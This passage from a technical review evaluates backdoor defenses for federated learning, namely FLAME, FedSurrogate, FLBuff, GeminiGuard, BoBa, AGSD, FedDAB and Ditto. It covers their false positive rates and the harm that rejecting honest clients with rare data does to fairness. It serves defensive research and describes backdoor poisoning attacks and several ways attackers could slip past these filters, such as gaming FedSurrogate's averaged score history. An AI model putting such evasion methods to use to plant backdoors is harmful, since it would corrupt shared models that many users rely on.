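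The protection therefore works against an attacker who takes over ordinary phones and uses whatever data they hold, but it is weak against one who can bring suitable data. These results also conflict with those of Lyu and colleagues, who saw undefended attacks succeed more often on uneven data. The studies differ in the share of attackers, the attacks and the way they split the data, so the cause of the conflict isn't clear. Before drawing conclusions about a defense, a tester should measure whether uneven data raises or lowers the ASR under plain averaging. If the ASR also falls under plain averaging, the attack has become weaker, and the tester should repeat the run with attackers who hold a balanced mix of classes and poison their last batch.

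### How to recognise each failure

A setting that is too strict for uneven data produces a low ASR, poor accuracy and many rejected honest updates, even in rounds without attackers. One that is too loose produces normal accuracy, a high ASR and a high acceptance rate for malicious updates. If both error rates are high, as in the table at the start of this section, changing the setting will only lower one error rate by raising the other. The symptoms below are easiest to see by comparing runs at Dirichlet α = 100 and α = 0.1 with the same settings.

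| Setting | Symptom on uneven data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Krum's and Multi-Krum's $f$ | Accuracy is below plain averaging's without attackers, and the server rejects the same clients in most rounds | Use larger batches. If the gap remains, noise isn't the cause |
| Trim fraction | Accuracy falls on classes that few clients hold, although the server rejects nobody | Trim less, and see whether those classes and the backdoor both return |
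| Clipping bound | The server shortens most honest updates and training slows | Raise the bound, then repeat the scaled attack |
| FLAME's cluster size | The server rejects nearly half of the clients without an attack, or rejects honest clients more often than malicious ones | Record the angles between honest updates and between honest and malicious ones |
| FLAME's noise | Accuracy stays low even when the server accepts every update | Set $\lambda$ to zero for one run |
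| RLR's threshold | The server reverses more than a quarter of weights without attackers, and accuracy stalls | Lower $\theta$, then add a second attacker |
| FLTrust's root dataset | The same honest clients get trust scores near zero, and the model is poor at the classes they hold | Add a few examples of those classes to the root dataset |

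## Measuring which honest clients are excluded

The main drawback of filtering updates is that it also rejects honest clients. Studies that measure this usually report a single average, the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of honest updates that a defense rejects. The FPR does not show which clients sent those updates.

### How many honest clients the defenses reject

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) compares a new defense with seven existing ones. Its experiments split the data unevenly (Dirichlet α = 0.5) among 20 clients, four of them malicious, and every client took part in all 100 rounds. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent for five of the existing defenses. The two rejection columns show the range over three attacks (a fixed trigger, DBA and Neurotoxin), and the other columns show averages.

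| Defense | Malicious clients rejected | Honest clients rejected | ASR | Accuracy, uneven data | Accuracy, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | – | – | 81.9 | 90.1 | 92.2 |
| FLAME | 99.8–100 | 31.9 | 1.8 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Snowball variant | 100 | 87.6 | 5.1 | 54.9 | 87.1 |
| FoolsGold | 58.0–99.3 | 32.5–42.1 | 25.9 | 86.3 | 91.0 |
| AlignIns | 30.5–35.0 | 40.3–42.2 | 60.7 | 87.6 | 91.0 |
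| FLShield | 12.0–12.5 | 5.4–9.3 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 91.7 |

AlignIns compares the directions and signs of updates, and FLShield has trusted participants check updates against their own data. Snowball groups similar updates and then applies a second detector that needs a warm-up period. Abacha and colleagues left out the second detector to fit within their 100 training rounds, so their Snowball results are weak evidence about the full method. FoolsGold reduces clients' weights rather than rejecting clients, so Abacha and colleagues counted a client as rejected if its weight fell below 0.5.

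None of the seven existing defenses combined a low attack success rate with a low false positive rate on CIFAR-10. One of them, AlignIns, rejected honest clients more often than malicious ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it caught at least 96% of the malicious clients and rejected between 6% and 29% of the honest ones, so its errors depend heavily on the dataset.

FLAME stopped the attacks here, although it failed against a fixed trigger in BackFed. The conditions were easier here because the same clients took part in every round, and malicious clients trained for five local epochs while honest clients trained for two, which probably made the malicious updates stand out.

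### How FLAME's cluster size sets its FPR

FLAME's false positive rate was between 31.4% and 32.0% on all four datasets and against all three attacks. If uneven data caused most of these rejections of honest clients, the rate should vary more between a dataset of handwritten digits and one with 100 classes of photographs.

The minimum cluster size is a simpler explanation. With 20 clients, FLAME's main cluster must contain at least 11. If the server admits exactly 11 clients, all of them honest, it excludes 5 of the 16 honest clients, or 31.25%. This figure is calculated from FLAME's published rule, and Abacha and colleagues don't report the cluster sizes. But it is close to the 31.9% value on CIFAR-10, and would match it if the server rejected every client in one round out of 100.

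If this explanation is right, the FPR also depends on how many attackers there are, because attackers fill some of the places outside the cluster. With 20 clients and a cluster of 11 honest ones, the numbers would be:

| Malicious clients | Honest clients rejected | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| 2 | 7 of 18 | 39% |
| 4 | 5 of 16 | 31% |
| 6 | 3 of 14 | 21% |
| 8 | 1 of 12 | 8% |

FLAME would then exclude the largest share of honest clients when nobody is attacking. A tester can easily check this by recording the cluster size in each round and repeating the run without attackers. If the cluster stays at its minimum size, making the clients' data more similar won't lower the false positive rate much.

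### What the rejections cost in accuracy

On uneven data, FLAME's accuracy was 83.3% on CIFAR-10, 6.8 percentage points below plain averaging (90.1%), and 56.8% on CIFAR-100, 13.0 points below plain averaging (69.8%). Abacha and colleagues attribute losses of 4.35 and 9.93 points to over-filtering, but those figures compare FLAME with their own method rather than plain averaging.

Much of this loss has little to do with uneven data. On even data, FLAME was still 3.6 points below plain averaging in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11.5 points below on CIFAR-100. Its clipping and noise may account for part of the gap. AlignIns rejected a larger share of honest clients on CIFAR-10 but lost only 2.5 points, so the FPR predicts accuracy poorly.

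The effect of uneven data is much clearer in the Snowball variant, which was 5 points below plain averaging on even data and 35 points below on uneven data. If it kept equally few clients in both cases, the same number of rejections led to a gap seven times as large when the rejected clients held data that the others lacked. Two honest clients are a small but fair sample of everyone when data are even, but they may have almost no examples of several classes when data are uneven.

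### Why an average FPR misleads

Suppose 100 honest clients each take part in 40 rounds. A defense with an FPR of 5% might reject each client's update in about two rounds, which would slow training slightly. With the same FPR, it might instead reject the same five clients in every round and never reject the other 95, and the model would then learn nothing from those five.

Counting rejections for each client separates these cases. If rejections were random, a given client would have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected in eight or more of its 40 rounds, and the chance of this happening to at least one of the 100 clients would be about 7%. If several clients have eight or more rejections, that is therefore good evidence that the defense is reacting to their data.

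The difference matters most for classes that few clients hold. Take FLAME's five rejections among 16 honest clients, and suppose only two of the 16 have pictures of ships. If the server picked the five at random, it would reject both ship clients in about 8% of rounds, and the model would still learn about ships in the rest. If both were always among the five, it would never learn about ships from an honest client. As the previous section explained, a client's unusual data push its updates in roughly the same direction every round, which is a reason to expect something closer to the second case.

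### Most rejected clients may be honest

An FPR of 10% sounds tolerable if a defense catches 99% of malicious updates. But honest updates usually far outnumber malicious ones, so a small share of them can be a large number. If $p$ is the share of updates that are malicious and TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of malicious updates that the defense rejects, the share of rejected updates that are honest is

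$$\frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}+p\,\text{TPR}}$$

For 100,000 updates, this gives:

| Malicious share | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Honest share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 9,000 | 48% |
| 1% | 990 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 9,990 | 99% |

With 10% attackers, about half of the rejected updates are honest. The lower rows may be more realistic for phones. Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, note that a phone system may have hundreds of millions of clients, of which only a tiny fraction are malicious. With 1% attackers, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.1% for nine out of ten rejected updates to be malicious.

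Filtering can still be worthwhile. With 1% attackers, the defense in the table excludes ten honest updates for every malicious one, which is justified if admitting a malicious update does more than ten times as much harm as losing an honest one for a round. But these false rejections are a strong reason not to punish clients for a single rejection. If each honest client has an independent 10% chance of rejection in each round, an operator who bans clients after one rejection should expect to ban 98.5% of the honest ones within 40 rounds.

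Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, note that a falsely accused client can lose its reputation, its place in future training, payments for taking part and opportunities to collaborate. They argue that designers should ask whether excluding a legitimate client does more harm than missing an attacker. The answer will differ between a phone excluded from one round and a hospital excluded from a consortium.

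### Who bears the cost

Taik and colleagues cite Touat and Bouchenak (2023) for evidence that defenses can mistake underrepresented clients for adversaries. They say that robustness researchers, including Touat and Bouchenak, often acknowledge false positives and build in ways to correct them. They are more critical of schemes that reward clients by measured contribution, because these tend to present exclusion as fair in itself. *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) also argues that outlier detection penalises minority clients in systems without a central server.

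The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues. In their tests with airline pictures, Krum never chose the ten honest clients that held the rare images. They also tested a defense that rejects no clients, in which the server averages all the updates and adds random noise to the result. The noise weakened the backdoor. Adding more of it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a whole and on its ordinary aeroplanes, but reduced it more on correctly labelled Southwest planes. A model learns rare inputs from few examples, so noise can more easily erase what it has learned about them. An FPR of zero therefore doesn't show that a defense is harmless to minority clients.

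All of this evidence comes from simulations on standard image datasets, where a rare class or an unusual airline stands in for a disadvantaged group. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and found that fewer than 10% included tests on data from the field the methods were meant for. It is unknown how many real patients or phone users robust aggregation disadvantages.

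### Could the server admit everyone and check the model instead?

An operator could avoid false positives by accepting every update and looking for backdoors in the finished model. Wang and colleagues prove that an exhaustive check is NP-hard. They also argue that a search guided by gradients, which repeatedly changes an input in the direction that most affects the output, can miss a backdoor almost every time.

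The example uses two simple networks whose inputs are lists of random numbers between 0 and 1. One network always outputs zero. The other also outputs zero unless the average of the numbers exceeds a threshold, which triggers the backdoor. The output is flat everywhere else, so a gradient search has no slope to follow and can find the backdoor only by starting inside it. The published proof sketch sets the threshold at one half, which half of all random inputs exceed, so it doesn't establish the result as written. A threshold of three quarters would establish it, because a random input of 784 numbers, the size of an MNIST picture, has less than a one in $10^{42}$ chance of exceeding that threshold.

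This shows that very well-hidden backdoors can exist, but not that typical ones are so hard to find. Also, real pictures aren't random numbers.

Another of their theorems concerns how small a backdoor can be. If tiny changes to certain inputs are enough to make a model misclassify them, an attacker can get the same wrong answers on the unchanged inputs by altering the weights of one layer. The size of the alteration is at most

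$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt m}{\rho}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the input changes, $m$ is the number of inputs under attack and $\rho$ measures how distinctly the layer responds to different examples. Attacking a quarter as many inputs halves the limit. A backdoor for a handful of rare inputs may therefore need a smaller change than an honest client's unusual data would cause. The theorem requires the layer to be at least as wide as the number of examples it covers, which few practical networks satisfy for a whole training set.

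### Why updates alone can't settle the question

Some people write the digit 1 with such a long upstroke that others read it as a 7. Suppose a client holds many of these images and labels them "1". If the writers meant 1, the client is honest and the model needs its data. If they meant 7, the client is carrying out almost the same attack as the one with Swedish sevens. The client sends the same update in both cases, apart from random variation, because training uses only the images and labels.

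A rule that uses only the updates must treat an honest client and an attacker alike when they send the same update. If it accepts that update with probability $a$, it rejects the honest client with probability $1-a$ and admits the attacker with probability $a$, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

Usually the honest and malicious updates will differ a little. Let $P_H$ and $P_M$ be the probability distributions of the honest client's and the attacker's updates. Then for any rule,

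$$\Pr(\text{reject honest})+\Pr(\text{accept malicious})\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_H,P_M)$$

The total variation distance, TV, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the previous section's example with a client-specific spread of $s=3$, TV is 0.47, so the two error rates of any rule based on the same measurement must add up to at least 53%. The cut-off of 2 in that example achieves this minimum, with errors of about 26% each.

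This argument applies to attackers who behave like honest clients with rare data, but not to an attacker who multiplies an update by 100, because no honest client would send such an update. An artificial trigger doesn't necessarily distinguish an attacker from an honest client, because honest data can contain similar patterns. For example, if a bird reserve stamps its logo on every photograph, a model trained on those photographs may learn to associate the logo with birds.

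Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, describe the same difficulty for clients with mislabelled data. Fairness methods give more weight to clients whose data give the model a high loss, while many robust methods give them less. But rare data and wrong labels both produce a high loss, and Wu and colleagues note that the two loss distributions can overlap completely. In their experiments on brain scans, a fairness method raised the weight of both kinds of client, and adding a robust method lowered it for both.

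### Ways around the argument

A server can avoid part of the problem if it has more information than a single round's updates or if it does something less drastic than rejecting a client.

A defense can keep a history of clients by accumulating scores over rounds, as the new one by Abacha and colleagues does. This history can clear an honest client that looks suspicious only by chance, but it can't explain why a minority client keeps deviating from the others.

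A server with trusted, correctly labelled examples of the long-upstroke 1 could test directly whether an update improves the model on them. However, Wang, Charles and colleagues note that servers often have no trusted data, and a small general sample may miss the disputed inputs. *FUSE* (2026), a method for screening updates, uses 20 trusted examples per class. If 1% of all 1s have the long upstroke, 20 random examples of the digit have an 82% chance of including none of them. It would take about 300 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one.

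Wu and colleagues use a further signal that doesn't depend on labels. Each client reports how widely the model's internal representations of the client's examples are spread, which indicates how well the model handles that kind of data. When the loss is high, a small spread suggests rare data that the model hasn't learned to tell apart, while a large spread suggests wrong labels, because the model can distinguish the examples but its predictions don't match their labels. This should help with ordinary pictures that carry wrong labels. It is less promising against edge-case backdoors, whose inputs are both rare and mislabelled and so may look like honest rare data. A malicious client could also report false values.

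Limiting each client's influence, for example by clipping updates, may be the most practical defence when the server has no trusted data. Suppose five honest clients hold long-upstroke 1s with the right label and one attacker labels the same characters "7". A filter that rejects all six as outliers leaves the model bad at these characters. With clipping, the five honest clients can together push the model about five times as hard as the attacker, so the correct label should win. Clipping favours whichever pattern more clients support, so attackers can still outvote a lone honest client. If no honest client holds the inputs under attack, no honest updates counteract the attacker's smaller but repeated push.

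Wang, Charles and colleagues suggest that personalisation, which gives each client its own version of the model, might ease the conflict between robustness and fairness. A client whose updates the server rejects could still adapt the shared model to its own data. Other people with similar data but too few examples to train on would not benefit.

### What to report for clients and classes

As Khan and colleagues found, few papers on defenses give results for individual clients. A simulation makes such results easy to collect, because the tester knows which clients are honest and what data they hold. The most useful ones are:

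- **Rejection rate for each honest client**, counted over the rounds in which it took part. Report the highest rate and the share of clients that the defense rejected more than half the time, with and without attackers.
- **Rejection rate by kind of data.** Compare clients that hold rare classes, or very little data, with the rest. A large gap shows that the errors aren't random.
- **Share of the total weight for each honest client**, for rules that shrink or reweight updates. Compare it with the client's share under plain averaging.
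- **Accuracy for each client** on examples of its own that it didn't train on. Compare it with plain averaging in a run without attackers.
- **Accuracy for each class, and for known rare kinds within a class.** Overall accuracy on aeroplanes would hide a failure on one airline's planes.
- **Honest share of rejected updates** at the proportion of attackers the operator expects, which is often far lower than in the test.

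Wang and colleagues summarise accuracy across clients with the *AP ratio* (for "accuracy parity"), the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest:

$$\text{AP ratio}=\frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

One way to measure how evenly a model serves clients is to divide the lowest client accuracy by the highest. The ratio is 1 if the model is equally accurate for all clients and 0 if it gets every example wrong for one of them. In a test with images of planes from the airline WOW, the ratio was lower under Krum than under plain averaging. Because the ratio depends on only two clients, it is unreliable when each client has few test examples. If 100 clients have two examples each and the model is right 80% of the time for everyone, there is a 98% chance that the ratio is zero because the model gets both examples wrong for at least one client. The average accuracy of the worst-served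 tenth of clients is more stable.

Accuracy for each class can also reveal improvements that barely change overall accuracy. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues report in *FedVal* that their defense raised accuracy on underrepresented labels from 32% to 53%. If one class in ten improved that much and the others stayed the same, overall accuracy on a balanced test set would rise by only about two points.

Results for each client don't always show how the model performs for groups of people within that client. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, point out that one client may hold data from several groups defined by attributes such as race, gender or age. The model's average accuracy at a hospital could stay the same while its accuracy for older patients fell, so a tester with access to such attributes should also report accuracy for each group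 within each client. In a live system, the server usually can't see these attributes or the clients' test data, so it would have to rely on clients to measure accuracy, and malicious clients could misreport it.

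## Methods built for uneven client data

A server can't always tell an attacker from an honest client with rare data, so newer methods take other approaches. Some average updates in groups before applying a standard aggregation rule. Others use signs of a backdoor that are meant to be more reliable than the distance between whole updates. A third approach changes local training so that honest updates differ less, and a fourth gives each client its own model. Each approach replaces the assumption that honest clients hold similar data with a different assumption.

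### Mixing updates before aggregation

*Bucketing*, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, is the simplest fix. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket and applies a rule such as Krum to the averages.

In the earlier example, clients hold +1 or −1 and Krum misses the average of 0. With five clients of each kind and buckets of two, each bucket averages +1, −1 or 0. Because five is odd, at least one bucket contains one client of each kind, and equal numbers of buckets average +1 and −1. The median of the five bucket averages is therefore always 0, and Krum with $f=0$ also picks 0.

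The drawback is that one malicious update contaminates its whole bucket. If two of ten clients are malicious, they can contaminate two of the five buckets, which raises the malicious share from 20% of clients to 40% of buckets. If three are malicious, they have a two in three chance of landing in different buckets and contaminating the majority.

Bucketing with $s$ inputs per bucket divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by $s$ but can multiply the attackers' share by $s$. The proof for Krum requires the attackers' share after bucketing to stay below 25%, so with buckets of two it applies only when fewer than 12.5% of clients are malicious. For the median and the geometric median, the limit with buckets of two is 25% of clients.

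The next table gives accuracy in percent on unevenly split MNIST, without attackers and with 20% of clients carrying out the mimic attack described earlier. The two tests used different versions of the dataset.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, buckets of two | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
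| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |

Bucketing helped every rule, but plain averaging still scored higher in both tests, at 98.8% and 92.7%. Krum remained weak under the mimic attack, where the share of attackers exceeded the limit in its proof. Bucketing with Krum also scored poorly in FLPoison. Ten attackers among 50 clients would contaminate about nine of the 25 buckets on average, and Krum then keeps only one bucket.

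*Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random groups with similar ones. In *nearest-neighbour mixing*, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies an ordinary rule. This removes the luck of the draw, so the guarantee holds in the worst case and not just on average. If a rule has the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ from earlier, mixing changes it to

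$$\kappa'\le\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

For Krum with 100 clients and one attacker, the bound falls from 5.9 to 0.56. With ten attackers, it rises slightly, from 6.6 to 6.7. The theoretical benefit is therefore largest when attackers are rare.

In the seven-client example, every client except the minority client at 3.0 has the same six closest updates, which are all but the minority client's. Six of the seven mixed updates are therefore identical, at (1.01, 0.008), and Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all return this value. Mixing cuts the backdoor component from 0.05 to 0.008 for Krum but raises it from 0 to 0.008 for the trimmed mean, because every mixed update contains a sixth of the attacker's update, which trimming can't remove. The minority client still has no influence on the result.

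Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on very uneven MNIST data (α = 0.1), with four of 17 clients malicious. The table gives accuracy in percent under whichever of five untargeted attacks lowered it most.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |

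Mixing gave the highest accuracy with all four aggregation rules, while bucketing made the geometric median less accurate. These figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so the final models may have been less accurate. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%.

Both methods replace the IID assumption with a limit on how far honest gradients spread around their average. Mixing also needs a value for $f$, and it compares every pair of updates, as Krum does. Neither paper tests a backdoor attack, so their results cover only ordinary accuracy.

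### FedSurrogate

FedSurrogate, which Abacha and colleagues published in May 2026, is a backdoor defense designed to reject fewer honest clients. It assumes that a backdoor mainly affects a few layers of the network, and that an attacker's behaviour stays suspicious from round to round. In each round, the server does the following:

1. For every layer, it computes the average cosine distance between clients' updates. It selects the five layers with the largest averages as *critical layers*.
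2. It groups the clients with HDBSCAN, using only the critical layers. It provisionally trusts the largest group, which must contain more than half of the clients, and treats everyone else as a suspect.
3. It gives each client an alignment score based on a fixed set of middle and late layers, and averages this with the client's scores from earlier rounds.
4. It moves trusted clients with unusually high scores to the suspects and rescues suspects with low scores.
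5. For each remaining suspect, it finds the most similar trusted client and copies that client's critical layers over the suspect's. It keeps the suspect's other layers.
6. It averages all the models, with a weight of 1 for trusted clients, 0.7 for rescued ones and 0.3 for those with replaced layers.

The alignment score is

$$\hat s_j=\cos\bigl(w_j-\bar w,\ \bar g\bigr)$$

where $w_j$ is the client's model, $\bar w$ is the average of all clients' models and $\bar g$ is their average update. The server rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. Abacha and colleagues write that honest clients score high, but their algorithm removes high scorers and rescues low ones.

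A small example suggests why the algorithm can work anyway. Suppose 16 honest clients each move 0.9 in the common direction and four attackers each move 1.4, so the average is 1. The honest clients move less than the average and get low scores, while the attackers move more and get high scores. In these experiments, malicious clients trained for longer than honest ones, so the score may partly detect extra training, which an attacker could avoid.

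The server can rescue only about half of the suspects, even if all are honest, because a rescued suspect's score must be no higher than 0.4 and no higher than the suspects' median. If 20 honest clients take part and the trusted group has its minimum size of 11, the server can rescue at most five of the nine suspects, so it rejects at least four honest clients. If four of the nine suspects are attackers, the same rule could rescue exactly the five honest ones. The main tests used four attackers, so FedSurrogate's FPR, like FLAME's, could be higher when nobody is attacking.

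With FedSurrogate, the attack success rate was at most 2.1% and the false positive rate was between 1.1% and 9.1% on four image datasets. Accuracy was 2.4 points below plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points below on CIFAR-100. The results table has exceptions to Abacha and colleagues' claim that FedSurrogate had the lowest false positive rate in every test. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FoolsGold caught 99.8% of malicious clients and rejected 1.0% of honest ones, while FedSurrogate rejected 7.9% of honest ones.

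The defense broke down when there were many attackers. With a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed below 2% until 35% of clients were malicious, then rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%. At 45%, only 11 of the 20 clients are honest, so a group of the required size would have to include all 11 to be entirely honest.

FedSurrogate was also tested against three stronger attacks. One poisons only the layers that matter most to the backdoor. The other two use knowledge of the defense to make malicious updates point in the same direction as honest ones. The ASR stayed below 2.6%, although the first attack raised the FPR to 16.4% on CIFAR-10. None of the three exploits the score history. Because the history is a plain average over all rounds, an attacker that scored 0.2 for 50 rounds could then score 0.9 for 20 rounds before its average passed 0.4.

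Replacing some of a client's layers does less harm than rejecting the client, but an honest client flagged by mistake still loses influence. If the server trusts 11 clients, rescues five and replaces layers for four, each of the four has 1.9% of the total weight instead of 5%. The server also replaces the layers in which clients' updates differ most, and for a minority client those may be the layers that contain what the model learned from its unusual data.

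### Comparing how models respond to the same inputs

In FLBuff, designed by Lyu and colleagues, the server runs a small set of its own examples through each client's model and records the output of the second-to-last layer. It passes these outputs through an encoder, a small network trained to place honest and malicious models far apart. The gap, or "buffer," should leave room for honest clients' models to spread out when their data differ.

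Training the encoder requires labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. Lyu and colleagues trained it with a single fixed-trigger attack on evenly split data, then applied the same encoder to other attacks and to uneven data. FLBuff therefore assumes that new backdoors resemble the one used for training.

For each client, the server lists the nearest half of the clients, then counts how many lists each client appears in. A client's weight is proportional to $e^{\text{count}}$, so a client that appears in three lists gets only 5% as much weight as one that appears in six. A minority client could therefore lose nearly all its influence even if the server never formally rejects it. Lyu and colleagues don't report how much weight honest clients received.

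*GeminiGuard*, a second method by Lyu and colleagues, needs no labelled attacks. It first groups clients by their model weights and by the cosine similarities and distances between those weights, then drops any client far from every group. It gives more influence to the remaining models whose responses in several layers are close to those of the others. It therefore relies on honest models responding alike even when their weights differ.

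GeminiGuard also needs examples on the server (50 by default), but they don't have to come from the same dataset. When Lyu and colleagues replaced CIFAR-10 images with ones from CIFAR-100, the highest ASR of the IBA attack rose only from 0.6% to 0.9%. Using three layers instead of one lowered the ASR by about one percentage point.

Across even data and five kinds of uneven data, the highest attack success rate (ASR) was 1.4% against FLBuff and 1.1% against GeminiGuard. Lyu and colleagues also built an attack against each defense. The attacker trains on both the backdoor and the ordinary task while keeping its update and its internal responses close to the average for honest clients. This attack's ASR against FLBuff was at most 1.9%.

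As with the CIFAR-10 results discussed earlier, some of these scores are lower than a clean model's ordinary mistakes would produce. The gap is much wider on unevenly split Sentiment140 tweets, where GeminiGuard's reported ASR was about 1%, while such mistakes alone would give more than 25% if they were spread evenly over the two classes. The low ASR would make sense if Lyu and colleagues tested only tweets that the model classified correctly without the trigger, but they don't say so.

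### Comparing clients with similar data

In *BoBa*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) try to compare each client only with similar clients. The server uses each client's update to estimate which classes that client has plenty of data for. It then puts clients with similar classes into overlapping groups of about equal size, with each client in about the same number of groups. The server runs an ordinary detection method within each group, and the groups' votes determine each client's weight. Because the groups overlap, one badly chosen group has less influence on the result.

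BoBa replaces the IID assumption with a narrower one, that honest clients with similar classes send similar updates. Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate below 0.1%. They designed the method for clients that hold different classes and amounts of data, so it may not help the hospital with an older scanner, whose classes may match everyone else's. If only one client has a certain class, the server also has no truly similar clients to compare it with. And the server has to infer what kinds of data each client holds, which some organisations may have joined a federated system to keep private.

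In AGSD, the method by Ali and colleagues, the server makes small adversarial changes to a few held-out examples and uses the models' responses to judge which group of clients to trust. It also keeps a history of each client, so clients gain or lose trust over time. AGSD doesn't assume that the largest group is honest, but it relies on the held-out data to expose backdoored models.

AGSD is also one of the few methods here that other researchers have tested. Lyu and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.6% to 5.6% on evenly split CIFAR-10 and 2.6% to 34.2% on uneven splits. The highest figure came from DBA when clients had different amounts of data. Lyu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so their test isn't neutral, but the loss of protection on uneven data is consistent with the problems Ali and colleagues reported themselves.

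### Making honest updates more alike

The methods so far work with honest updates as clients send them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduce FedDAB in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*. It is designed to reduce the differences between honest updates during local training, by adding a term to each client's loss. The term rewards the client's current model for representing an input as the shared model does, and penalises it for staying close to the client's previous model.

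One half of the term compares the directions of these representations. If $a$ is the current model's cosine similarity to the shared model and $b$ is its similarity to the client's previous model, the default settings give

$$-\ln\frac{e^a}{e^a+e^b}$$

This half of the term is 0.51 when $a=0.9$ and $b=0.5$, and 0.91 when the values are swapped, so training pushes the client towards the shared model. The other half does the same for distances.

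The server then makes two checks on each update. It computes the update's average cosine similarity to the others, and it measures how often the signs of the 30% of weights that the update changes most match the majority's. The sign check also uses the previous three rounds. The server rejects a client if either result is at least one standard deviation from the median, and shortens accepted updates that are longer than their median length.

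A threshold of one standard deviation is strict. If honest clients' results followed a normal distribution, 32% would fail each check. If the two checks were also independent, 53%, or about 11 of every 20, would fail at least one. Real results may be less spread out or more closely related, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a false positive rate.

Their tests do show that the added loss term helps, particularly when the server's checks are weak. On CIFAR-100 with 30% of clients malicious, it had the following effect on the average ASR:

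| Server's checks | Without the loss term | With the loss term |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 15.2% | 9.2% |
| Direction and signs of all weights | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Direction and signs of the most-changed half | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The same experiment shows how uneven data weaken a filter. With the direction check alone and no added loss term, the ASR was below 3% at α = 1.0 but between 21% and 33% at α = 0.5. With the complete method, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 2.2% to 5.8% even at α = 0.1.

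On Sentiment140, FedDAB's ASR was 40% to 45%, almost the same as FoolsGold's. Some of its best results are also hard to explain. When 70% of clients were malicious, its average ASR was only about 14%, although the medians that define normal behaviour should then have come from the attackers. For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured ASR in the round with the highest accuracy, so they may have missed rounds in which the backdoor was stronger.

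FedDAB assumes that honest clients run the modified training and that it brings their updates close enough together. The training adds computation on every device, and the operator has to control the training software. The server's sign history took 5.9 GB for 100 clients and grows in proportion to their number, so 100,000 clients would need about 5.9 TB. The loss term could make the model learn less from a minority client, since it discourages the client's model from moving away from the shared one. Attackers can use the same term to make their updates look more normal, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test an attack designed for FedDAB.

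### A personal model for each client

Personalisation lowers the cost of rejecting an honest client. In *Ditto* (2021), Li, Hu and colleagues train a shared model $w^*$ in the usual way, while each client also trains a personal model $v_k$ by minimising

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac\lambda2\lVert v_k-w^*\rVert^2$$

$F_k$ is the loss on the client's own data, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the personal model is tied to the shared one. At $\lambda=0$ the client learns alone, and at very large values its personal model becomes a copy of the shared model.

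Suppose the seven clients' shared model is 1.05 on the first coordinate after filtering, but the minority client's data favour 3.0. If that client's loss is $\frac12(v-3)^2$ and $\lambda=1$, its personal model settles at 2.03, which closes about half the gap between the shared model and the value its data favour.

The same formula does not weaken a backdoor that the client's data don't contradict. If the loss is flat in the backdoor direction, only the second term matters there, and for any positive $\lambda$ it is smallest when the personal model has the same backdoor component as the shared model. Client examples that contradict the backdoor would weaken it, but few clients have examples that contain the attacker's trigger.

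Li and colleagues measured robustness as average accuracy on honest clients, including under model replacement, so their results provide little evidence about the attack success rate. Qin, Yao and colleagues tested backdoors directly in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023). They found that methods in which clients share only part of the model were considerably more robust than methods in which they share the whole model, such as Ditto.

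Ditto assumes that each client has enough good data to correct the shared model for itself, but a typical Sentiment140 user does not have enough. Each client also has to train and store a second model.

### How strong the evidence is

Neither FLPoison nor BackFed includes FedSurrogate, FLBuff, GeminiGuard, BoBa, AGSD or FedDAB. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from their designers, who typically report their own method as the best on a few standard image datasets, often with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5. Three of BoBa's six authors also worked on FLBuff and GeminiGuard, so these three methods aren't independent lines of work. The table compares the main tests of the four methods with the most detailed results.

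| Method | Datasets | Uneven data | Clients per round | Attack designed for the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSurrogate | Four image | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | All 20 | Yes |
| FLBuff | Three image, one text | Five kinds | 10 of 100 | Yes |
| GeminiGuard | Three image, one text | Five kinds | 10 of 100 | Yes |
| FedDAB | Three image, one text | Dirichlet, mainly α = 1.0, also 0.1 to 0.8 | All 20 | No |

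In each case, the people who designed the defense also designed the attack used to test it. They had little reason to look for a better attack once the first had failed.

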